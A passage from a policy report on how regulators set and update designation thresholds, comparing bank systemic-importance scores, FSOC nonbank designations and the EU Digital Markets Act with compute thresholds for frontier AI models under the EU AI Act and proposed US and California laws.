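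The Basel Committee capped the formula's substitutability category at 500 points because banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody scored higher than it had intended. Every indicator is a share of a total, so a bank's score can fall when its rivals grow, even if the bank has not changed. American regulators run a second calculation with fixed conversion rates for dollar amounts, and each bank has to meet the higher of the two surcharges.

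Supervisors can also overrule the result, but according to the Basel Committee's *G-SIB assessment methodology score calculation* (2014), they may adjust a score only in exceptional cases. The Committee's page on *Global systemically important banks* confirms that a bank can end up in a higher or lower step than its score implies. The first list, in 2011, had 29 banks, including two that their home supervisors had added by judgment. Judgment can also favour banks. In 2022 the Committee agreed to calculate a second set of scores for banks based in the euro area's banking union, treating their business in other member countries as domestic. These scores can lower a bank's surcharge but not raise it. European governments and banks had asked for this kind of recognition for years.

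Designation still rests mainly on the score. A supervisor who departs from it has to explain why to counterparts in other countries, whose banks compete with the favoured one. A national AI regulator acting alone would not have this useful check.

### Banks that shrink for the last day of the year

The scores depend on figures for the end of the financial year, which gives firms a reason to window dress, or temporarily change their reported figures around that date.

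Suppose the invented bank lets about a quarter of its short-term lending to other financial firms, and about a quarter of its borrowing from them, expire in late December. Its share of such lending falls from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, its share of borrowing from 2.6 to 2.0 percent, and its share of total exposures from 2.5 to 2.4 percent. The score drops by about 9 points to 227. The bank needs €3 billion less capital for a year, even though it can lend as before in the second week of January.

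Markus Behn and co-authors at the European Central Bank found in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that systemically important banks cut several kinds of activity at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks that stood to gain more from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Activity can also fall in December for reasons unrelated to the score, such as clients closing their books and national bank taxes that also use year-end figures, but those reasons do not explain why banks with more to gain from a lower score would cut more.

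Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 paper for the Bank for International Settlements. As Jones (2024) reports in *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital rules*, they estimated that up to 13 banks in the EU would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements without window dressing. Even as an upper estimate, that is large compared with a worldwide list of about thirty banks. A later working paper by Naylor, Corrias and Welz, which the Basel Committee (2024) cites in its consultation paper, used data that banks had supplied for an impact study and attributed the window dressing to the framework itself.

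In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the whole year. This would remove nearly all the gain from briefly cutting lending at year-end. If the invented bank cut its lending for ten days, its average score would fall by a quarter of a point instead of nine points. Banks complained about the work involved, and the industry's lobbyists asked for an average of four quarter-ends, which banks already report. That would be better than using one date, but a bank that can temporarily lower its figures in December can also do so at the end of other quarters.

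The proposal has not yet changed the scores. The Basel Committee's 2025 assessment, published twenty months after the proposal, still used data for the end of 2024.

Jones also reports a Committee study which found that G-SIBs' share of activity shrank in every category of systemic importance over the framework's first decade. The surcharge probably caused some of this decline, despite window dressing. A bank that lends less all year in order to hold less capital is responding as the Committee hoped, and basing the surcharge on averages would keep this incentive in place.

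The AI laws are less exposed to this trick, since training compute adds up over the whole run and California's revenue threshold covers a full calendar year. A developer could lower one year's revenue by delaying a contract until January, but it could not drop below the threshold for a single night. A law that counted a developer's users, or the chips it controls, on one particular date would be vulnerable to the same trick.

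### Four American companies that shed the label

After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if trouble at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, have to agree. The power exists because of companies like the insurer AIG, which no bank supervisor oversaw properly and which the government rescued in 2008.

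The Council's 2012 rule, with which FSOC (2023) begins the history of its guidance, first filtered companies by numerical thresholds. A company passed if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. The Council then studied the companies that passed individually, first using public data and later using documents from the companies.

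The Council designated four companies. It designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013, and the insurer Prudential that September. MetLife, another insurer, had reached the last stage of review in July 2013, but the Council did not designate it until December 2014. The Council's insurance expert dissented in the votes on Prudential and MetLife.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down its designation. She found that the Council had broken its own guidance by assuming that MetLife was in distress and working out what would happen next, instead of assessing how vulnerable the company was to distress. She also found that it had failed to estimate the losses to MetLife's trading partners and had refused to weigh the cost of regulation to the company. The government appealed, then dropped the case in 2018 under a new administration.

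The Council's approach was sensible. A regulator that worries about rare disasters has good reason to assume the disaster happens and ask how much damage it would do, because nobody can estimate its probability. In 2006, for example, an analyst would have rated AIG's collapse very unlikely. But the Council had written down a different method, and a court held it to that method. An AI regulator should be careful about committing itself to showing how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, because it would then probably never designate a model that had not already caused one.

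GE Capital got out of its designation by changing its business. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the unit, and in June 2016 the Council lifted the designation. By then GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, relied far less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned an American bank. Shareholders had disliked the finance business since the crisis, so the designation was not the only motive for the sale, though GE made leaving federal supervision an explicit aim. Many of the assets went to banks, which regulators already supervise. This looks like a success, because the company removed the features that the Council had identified as dangerous, which a firm does not do by staying at 49 employees to avoid a threshold.

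The Council voted to remove AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018. Both companies were still very large, although AIG had shrunk a good deal since the crisis. The Council has not designated any company in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

The rules for doing so have changed with the presidency. In 2019, under President Trump, the Council decided to look first at risky activities across an industry and to designate single companies only as a last resort. It also had to weigh costs against benefits and judge how likely a company was to fail, much as Judge Collyer had demanded. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped all of these requirements. The Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), proposed in March 2026, would replace the 2023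 version. The vote was unanimous, and the new text would generally bring back the 2019 approach, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the effect as a longer and narrower path to designation.

The proposal was apparently still pending in the autumn. Newsroom America reports that nonbank designations were on the agenda in July, but the Treasury's account of the September meeting, which the outlet published as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), records votes only on minutes and a $9.3 million budget. In July, CIGFO, a group of federal inspectors general, published its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). It audited the 2023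 process, which the Council was already trying to abolish and had never used to designate a company.

### Making the company disprove the case

The EU's Digital Markets Act shifts to companies the burden that the Council failed to meet in court. The Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", large technology companies that stand between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, combine a user's personal data from different services without consent. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if one of its core services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years running. A company that meets these thresholds must notify the European Commission, and it can avoid designation only by proving that it is not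 a gatekeeper despite meeting them.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to avoid designation. It met the first condition through its market value, but argued that this value came mainly from its business in China. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, that its users spread their time over several platforms, and that it had no wider family of products to lock them into. The Commission rejected these arguments and designated the company on 5 September 2023, about two months after receiving its notification.

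ByteDance sued in November 2023 and asked for an expedited ruling. The General Court dismissed the action in July 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024). The judges thought that ByteDance's high market value, combined with its many European users, showed that it had the means to make money from those users. They also noted TikTok's rapid growth. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) required arguments that call the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility", and ByteDance's did not meet that standard.

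ByteDance appealed. According to Courthouse News, its lawyers said at a hearing in May 2026 that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers in a law meant for entrenched giants, and the Commission replied that the law was supposed to apply before a platform became untouchable. Both descriptions of TikTok seem fair, and a numerical presumption moves doubtful cases like this one into the regulated group.

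In October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If a company presents such arguments, the Commission must open a market investigation rather than reject them outright. The company must submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel objects that ordinary competition law puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets companies bring new evidence to court, so the Act reaches similar results with much less proof. He is right about the difference, but legislators chose it because the older kind of case could last a decade. The court had not ruled when Schrepel wrote, and it does not have to follow the opinion.

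Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* sets out three possible results of a rebuttal: the Commission can accept it at once, as it did for Samsung's web browser, reject it at once, as it did for ByteDance, or open an investigation. All five services that it investigated after a rebuttal escaped designation: Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, Apple's iMessage, and the social network X. These services had enough users to meet the threshold but were weak competitors or marginal to their markets. The rebuttal therefore corrected some of the threshold's errors, although five services are too few to say whether the investigators were too lenient.

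Apple argued that it ran several App Stores, one for each type of device, and that most of them would have been too small to meet the thresholds alone. In July 2026 the General Court ruled that they were one service because they all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The ruling resembles the rules that count companies under common control as one. If an AI developer sold ten versions of a model as ten models, a regulator might also count them as one.

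The Commission can also designate a service that does not meet the numerical thresholds. Apple's iPad operating system had too few individual users, but it had eleven times the required number of business users, and the Commission thought that customers were locked in. It designated the system in April 2024, nearly eight months after opening an investigation. This is the closest existing parallel to the power under the AI Act to designate models below the training compute threshold.

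### The AI Act's version

The AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP belong in its systemic-risk category, and it lets the Commission designate smaller models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that line or of learning that it will. The developer of the 50,000-chip training run from the start of this report would know before training began that the run would cross the line, so its two weeks would start before the run did. If they started only when the run passed 10^25 operations, on its seventh day, the notice could arrive on day 20, with the total already at 3.2 × 10^25. According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, early notice matters because compliance is much harder to ensure once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

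The provider can attach arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. This is harder than the rebuttal under the Digital Markets Act, because ByteDance had to cast serious doubt on a presumption, while an AI provider has to demonstrate that the risk is absent. Article 52 also has no investigation stage, so the Commission simply accepts or rejects the arguments. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can hardly show that it lacks one, so few frontier developers could succeed. Developers of clumsy or outdated models that used a lot of compute for little result are probably the right ones to exempt, and they have a better chance because they can show scores far below those of the leading models.

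The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom it recruited partly to give such alerts. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute or its cost, the kinds of input and output, performance on benchmarks, the model's autonomy and tools, and its number of users. The Act presumes a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model, the same figure as in the Digital Markets Act.

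Unlike the Basel indicators, the Annex XIII criteria have no weights. A provider cannot work out from them whether its model qualifies, and two officials could reach different answers from the same facts. The European Commission has said in preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could then designate a small model that becomes dangerous when it can act on its own, such as one distilled from a larger model to stay under 10^25 FLOP. This would not extend to biology models such as Evo 2, which are normally too narrow to count as general-purpose.

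The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet. As of early December 2026, there was no official record of it designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of the models in the category, so any designation should become public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a detailed account of enforcement in November, reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their safety incidents, but mentions no designation.

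This silence is weak evidence about the power's value. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, as Stan reported, and most of the leading models are above the threshold anyway. Uuk also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute, because the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission can designate a model that nobody notified, but if it cannot check a declaration of 9 × 10^24 operations, it will struggle to find the small models that deserve designation.

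### Courts, clocks and politics

A regulator using judgment can consider things a number leaves out. Twelve or thirteen indicators describe a bank better than total assets do, though a regulator relying on them would still have passed over Silicon Valley Bank. But each decision requires evidence and time, and others can sue or lobby the regulator who makes it.

| Procedure | Who has to prove the case | Time taken | Result so far |
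|---|---|---|---|
| Basel bank scores | A supervisor who wants to depart from the score | A new list each year | Some banks shrink at year-end |
| Oversight Council | The Council | 17 months for MetLife, from the last stage of review | Court struck down one designation, Council lifted three, none since 2014 |
| Digital Markets Act, above the numbers | The company | Two months for ByteDance | Upheld once, appeal undecided in October 2026 |
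| Digital Markets Act, below the numbers | The Commission | Nearly eight months for the iPad system | Designated |
| AI Act, below 10^25 FLOP | The Commission | No deadline | No official record of use |

Litigation weakens designation most where the regulator has to prove the danger. MetLife's lawsuit permanently ended its designation after 15 months. ByteDance and Apple have spent about three years in court, but a European designation normally stays in force while a company challenges it, and a judge refused ByteDance's request for a suspension. Both companies have had to comply since March 2024. The number of cases therefore matters less than whether companies must comply while their cases are pending.

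Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for financial firms. MetLife was much the same company after 17 months of review. A developer may replace its best model within six months, so a designation that takes eight months would arrive after most users had moved on. Under Article 52 the designation applies to the model, so the Commission would have to start again with the successor. The provider's right to request a reassessment also comes too late, because the provider must wait six months after the decision and may have replaced the model by then.

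The law could fix most of these problems by designating the developer instead of each model. One decision would then cover every comparable model the company released over the next two years or so, including those still in training, and would lapse unless the regulator renewed it. This seems a better use of a regulator's few technical staff than designating one model after another. The law could also let the regulator impose lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and keeping records, on the day it opens a case, and require audits only after a final decision. If the provisional decision turned out to be wrong, a small developer would have done some unnecessary paperwork.

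Designation by judgment is hard to protect from political pressure. The Council has issued three sets of guidance since 2012 and is preparing a fourth, and it released AIG and Prudential from designation soon after a change of president. The power to designate may influence companies even when it isn't used, but a company that fears it can wait for an administration that is unlikely to use it. In Europe, the Commission would decide whether to designate an American model while also negotiating trade with the United States, and it could avoid a dispute by not designating the model.

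A regulator also takes less legal risk by not designating a company, because a designated company has good reason to sue, while the people an undesignated company might harm rarely can. One exception is Opera, a Norwegian browser company that went to court to have Microsoft's Edge labelled a gatekeeper and lost, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*. Perhaps only a rival would have as direct a commercial reason to demand the designation of a dangerous AI model, and its motives would be suspect. The scientific panel's alerts are a partial remedy. They would have more force if the Commission had to answer each one in public within a fixed time, which Article 52 does not require.

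A fixed number holds up much better under all of these pressures. The Commission did not have to accuse ByteDance of anything before the company's duties began. The Council judged each company on its merits, which was the most careful method of all, but no company is now supervised under it. The record supports a low numerical threshold that starts the process and puts the burden on the company, with regulators designating companies below it only in the few cases they can document well.

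### Whether anyone wants the label

A bank may have reason to want to be designated systemically important. The label comes close to saying that the government would rescue the bank, so lenders may charge it less, and the regulator would then be giving it a subsidy along with the surcharge. *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) studied share prices around the G-SIB reforms. The new regulation lowered the value of the banks it covered, but officially naming those banks raised it, which offset part of the loss.

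The nonbank companies clearly saw the label as a net burden. MetLife went to court to escape it, and its shares rose about 5 percent on the day it won. General Electric sold most of a business with more than $500 billion in assets, and investors led by Carl Icahn pressed AIG to break itself up partly for the same reason. An insurer benefits less than a bank from an implied promise of rescue because its customers cannot withdraw their money overnight. The gatekeeper label benefits competitors such as Opera rather than the gatekeepers, most of which have also gone to court. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reports a partial success for Meta in a case under the Digital Markets Act.

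No government has promised to rescue an AI developer, so the subsidy is a smaller worry for AI. A more likely advantage is prestige, because the Commission's list of models with systemic risk will also be an official list of the most capable models in the world. A developer just behind the leaders might be pleased to appear on it. Customers could also take a listing as a sign that the EU has checked the model, when the provider may only have declared its compute. The Commission could easily prevent this by publishing, next to each name, how the model came to be listed and whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

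## Updating a threshold

A regulator who designates companies one at a time can take account of changes since the law passed, but a fixed number in a statute can go badly out of date even if no firm tries to avoid the threshold. American merger law and banking law have both had this problem for decades and have handled it very differently.

### Merger and bank thresholds

In 1976 Congress required firms to report mergers above $15 million, and it did not change that threshold until 2000. By then the American economy, measured in current dollars, had grown more than fivefold. A threshold that kept pace would have been about $80 million, so the increase to $50 million in 2001 made up only part of the difference.

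The law that raised the figure also required the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year in line with gross national product, starting in 2005. The threshold was $53.1 million that year and is $133.9 million in 2026. It fell in 2010, from $65.2 million to $63.4 million, because the economy had shrunk. The Commission calculates the new figure each January but has no discretion over it, so there is no point in lobbying for a different one.

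But indexing a threshold preserves any mistake in the original figure. Wollmann's study of the 2001 change found that mergers between competitors rose sharply in the newly exempt range. If $50 million was too high then, $133.9 million is too high now by about the same proportion.

Many bank thresholds do not adjust automatically. The $10 billion line at which the debit card fee cap starts has not changed since 2010, while the economy has roughly doubled in dollar terms, so a bank that crosses the line today is about half as large relative to the economy as one that crossed it then. Long delays may also lead to overcorrection. In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion line to $250 billion, although keeping pace with the economy would have taken it only to about $69 billion.

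In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, decided to index many of the thresholds in its regulations to consumer prices, adjusting them every two years. It first reset the old numbers. Since 1993, banks with at least $500 million in assets had needed an independent yearly audit. The new threshold is $1 billion, close to what inflation alone would give. The threshold for an auditor's check of internal controls, set at $1 billion in 2005, rose to $5 billion. Inflation would have raised it to about $1.65 billion, so most of the increase was a decision to supervise fewer banks closely. Drafters considering a proposal to index a threshold should check the starting number as well as the formula.

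The Corporation could change only its own regulations. The $10 billion line is in a statute, so it will stay there until Congress acts.

### Why compute is harder to index

Prices and revenues mostly rise, so the usual question about a dollar threshold is how fast to raise it. For training compute, there are good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At fourfold growth, a developer that trains its best model with 10^25 operations today will reach 10^26 in about 20 months without gaining on its rivals. If the law is meant to cover only the few leading developers, the threshold has to rise.

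Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations needs 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and 10^25 after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). If the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall.

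Tripling is a round figure close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The last column of this table applies each rate to the American threshold, which President Biden's order introduced in October 2023.

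| Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | Time until 10^26 becomes 10^25 | Compute in December 2026 that matches 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 5 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 1.5 × 10^25 |

On the central estimate, a developer can now match a 2023 training run of 10^26 operations with less than half the compute of the European threshold. The true figure may be even lower, because the measurement covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, and developers have since gained a lot from reinforcement learning and distillation. But it measures how well models predict text, which is an uncertain guide to how well they hack or do biology.

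The two purposes now lead to very different thresholds. A threshold that started at 10^26 in October 2023 and rose fourfold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs would be about 8 × 10^27 today. One that fell as algorithms became more efficient would be about 4 × 10^24, some 2,000 times lower. A drafter therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before choosing how to update it.

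Even a law about dangerous abilities probably shouldn't lower its threshold by as much as efficiency improves. Software owners fix flaws and DNA companies start screening orders, so an ability that was alarming in 2023 may do less damage in 2028. That is a reason to review the threshold against what models can do, since a formula based on efficiency would ignore how well people have prepared.

### How many models will be above the line

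Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have crossed each fixed threshold by the end of 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI worldwide, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assume that developers use 40 percent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

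They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023 the largest model in their data was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Models trained with at least a tenth as many operations used about 90 percent of all the training compute that year.

| Group of models | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
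|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

Rough arithmetic shows why more new models exceed the fixed thresholds each year. Historically, each tenfold band of model sizes has received about ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band has held about the same number of models. If 15 new models appear in each band every year, and the largest run starts at exactly 10^26 and quadruples every year, the range above 10^26 widens by 0.6 of a tenfold band annually. That puts 0.6 × 15, or nine, new models above 10^26 in the first year, then 18, 27 and 36 in the next three. The total is 90, not far from the 81 in the full forecast.

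Kumar and Manning acknowledge weaknesses in their forecast. Their data come from a list of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, so the forecast is closer to a lower bound. But some models on the list would fall outside European law, for example because their developers offer them only in China. The forecast also counts models, while much of a regulator's work depends on the number of developers. The 33 models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 in June 2025 came from 12 companies.

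Counts since then are hard to compare with the forecast. CSIS listed three models above 10^26 in May 2026, one more than Kumar and Manning had found 13 months earlier. At that pace, the forecast for 2028 would be far too high. Developers have become more secretive about compute, so the true number is probably larger than three. But some of the slow growth may be real, since Anthropic's McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26. Developers may also be putting more of their compute into research and running models than the forecast assumes.

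### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning's alternative is to define the threshold by its distance from the largest training run so far. They call this a frontier-connected threshold, which is a type of frontier-relative threshold. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the law might cover every model trained with more than 10^26. The number of new models covered each year stays near 15, because the threshold rises with the largest run. A regulator could plan its staff around that number, which it cannot do if the workload may triple in four years.

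A frontier-relative threshold would make planning harder for a developer, because its duties would depend on runs that its rivals keep secret. California's SB 53 lists what the state's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal database, the list includes whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A fixed compute threshold does quite well on the first two criteria. A frontier-relative threshold fails the first unless somebody publishes the current number.

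A single huge run could also release other developers from their duties. If the largest run used 10^27, the threshold is 10^26, and a developer that used 3 × 10^26 is above it. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the first developer falls below it, although its model is as dangerous as before. The Basel scores for big banks have the same flaw, since a bank's score can fall because a competitor grew.

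These problems have workable remedies. Large developers could report their compute to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish one threshold each January, as the Federal Trade Commission does for mergers. A model that has exceeded the threshold could stay subject to the rules for a few years. The moving threshold could also apply only to audits and other expensive duties, while a low, fixed threshold applied to incident reporting.

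SB 27, a Californian bill introduced on 7 December 2026, ranks companies instead. It would limit the share of compute that the biggest AI companies can use for recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

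Ranking permanently fixes the number of companies covered. A lab could avoid the rules by slowing down to become the sixth fastest, but that is roughly what the bill is meant to achieve. An obvious gap is that a lab already in sixth place would be exempt even if it were only a few weeks behind. Someone would also have to measure speed, which is harder to define than size.

### Who may change the number

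Lawmakers can leave the updating to a formula, an official or themselves.

| Route | Who decides | What can block or undo a change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the law | Nobody, once the law has passed | A new law | Merger threshold |
| Delegated act | European Commission | An objection from the Parliament or the Council | AI Act's 10^25 |
| Agency regulation | The agency | Lawsuits, a new law | Vetoed SB 1047; early versions of SB 53 |
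| Recommendation followed by a new law | State legislature and governor | A failed vote or a veto | SB 53 as passed |
| Executive action | President or a department | The next president | Biden's 10^26 |

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without new legislation. *Article 51* requires the Commission to do this when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because it puts more models above the line. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the threshold should rise with the leading models, but the Commission has a lot of discretion.

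Before changing the threshold by delegated act, the Commission must consult national experts. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. A change could happen within a year, but the threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force. EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can clearly change the number this way, but replacing compute with revenue would probably need new legislation. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

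California has moved away from this approach. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year by regulation, subject to a board's approval. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer so that the law would keep up with the technology. Legislators removed that power in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among several changes made in response to opposition. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, which the legislature may ignore.

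This process is slow for such a fast-moving technology. According to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page, the California Department of Technology will consider only public comments submitted before 1 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face became known after that date. An ordinary Californian law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, when those comments will be 19 months old. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it will have fallen about fivefold by then.

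Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describe a dilemma in which early action can lock in bad policy and late action can leave serious risks in place. The risk of lock-in is a good reason for caution with new duties, but a weaker one for caution with a threshold. A regulator that has lowered a threshold too far can raise it again, and the companies involved will have lost some staff time.

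Agencies can usually move faster than legislatures, but American courts limit what agencies may do. When Congress hands a decision to an agency, it has to give the agency a principle to follow, and California's courts similarly expect the legislature to settle the basic policy itself. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that lowered a threshold without explicit permission would therefore take a large legal risk. A statute that sets the number and specifies who may change it and what the change should achieve would be much safer.

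LawAI, a legal research institute, gave California similar advice when the state was preparing its 2025 report on frontier AI. It recommended that the law state its purpose, require regular reviews, and name an updater with enough information and expertise. The purpose matters because it determines whether the threshold should rise or fall. An instruction to "adjust the threshold as technology develops" would let an agency justify either 10^25 or 10^28. If the law instead required the agency to cover any model about as capable as the leading ones of 2026, the direction would be clear, and a court could check whether the agency had complied.

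Executive action is the quickest way to update a threshold, but the least durable. President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date, but his successor revoked the order. The department's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, an export control rule that also used a 10^26 threshold, was dropped by the new administration that May.

Lobbying happens on every route except the formula. The companies just above a threshold have the most to gain from raising it, and they have many chances to stop a bill in a legislature. An agency has to publish its reasons and answer comments, which makes bad arguments easier to spot. But the public pays less attention to a technical rule than to a bill, so companies may be the only ones to comment. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a commission adjust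 a 10^26 threshold by regulation. It is unclear whether that would reduce lobbying or only make it less visible.

### The American dispute over 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with a lower compute threshold than any American state has adopted. The rules in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would need independent evaluators and a strong security programme, and the government could block dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies above the threshold.

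In October, a draft bill based on the proposal leaked. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called it a translation of the June ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

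Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the costs would also fall on smaller firms and independent developers, and so favour companies with more money. It puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks has a point about size. If the leading models take 10^27 operations to train, Kumar and Manning's rule of one-tenth of the largest run would put the threshold at 10^26, which is already the threshold in American law. (A largest run of 10^27 would also mean that the largest runs have grown only about 2.7 times a year since Gemini Ultra in 2023, more slowly than Kumar and Manning forecast.) Sacks's argument about ability is weaker, because a threshold of 10^26 misses the smaller frontier models that Anthropic released in 2026.

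The claim about small firms is hard to reconcile with the June proposal. A start-up with a 10^25 model, $30 million in revenue and an $80 million research budget would have no obligations, because it would meet neither of the company tests. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's argument does not mention those tests. His objection would be much stronger if the leaked draft had dropped them, but Cimino's description does not suggest that it did.

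The argument is strongest about what will happen eventually. At the price used earlier in this report, 10^25 operations cost roughly $14 million, and that will fall, so before long any large software company could train such a model. The revenue test would also exclude fewer companies over time. A company that earns $100 million from AI and grows by 50 percent a year passes the $500 million threshold after about four years. Indexing the threshold to inflation at 3 percent would raise it only to about $563 million by then, which would make little difference. If the law is meant to cover only a handful of companies, it needs a moving threshold for spending or revenue as well as for compute, or a date by which Congress must review all of these numbers.

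Safety advocates attacked the same draft for a different reason, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A rival federal draft keeps thresholds of roughly 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*). It relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year, and gives nobody the power to block a model.

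### California's November report and the ASSURE Act

On 18 November 2026 California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that its Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts. The recommendations in the Governor's summary include baseline standards, set by the state, that "all AI companies" must follow, and independent testing throughout training, development and release. None of them sets a new number for the compute or revenue threshold.

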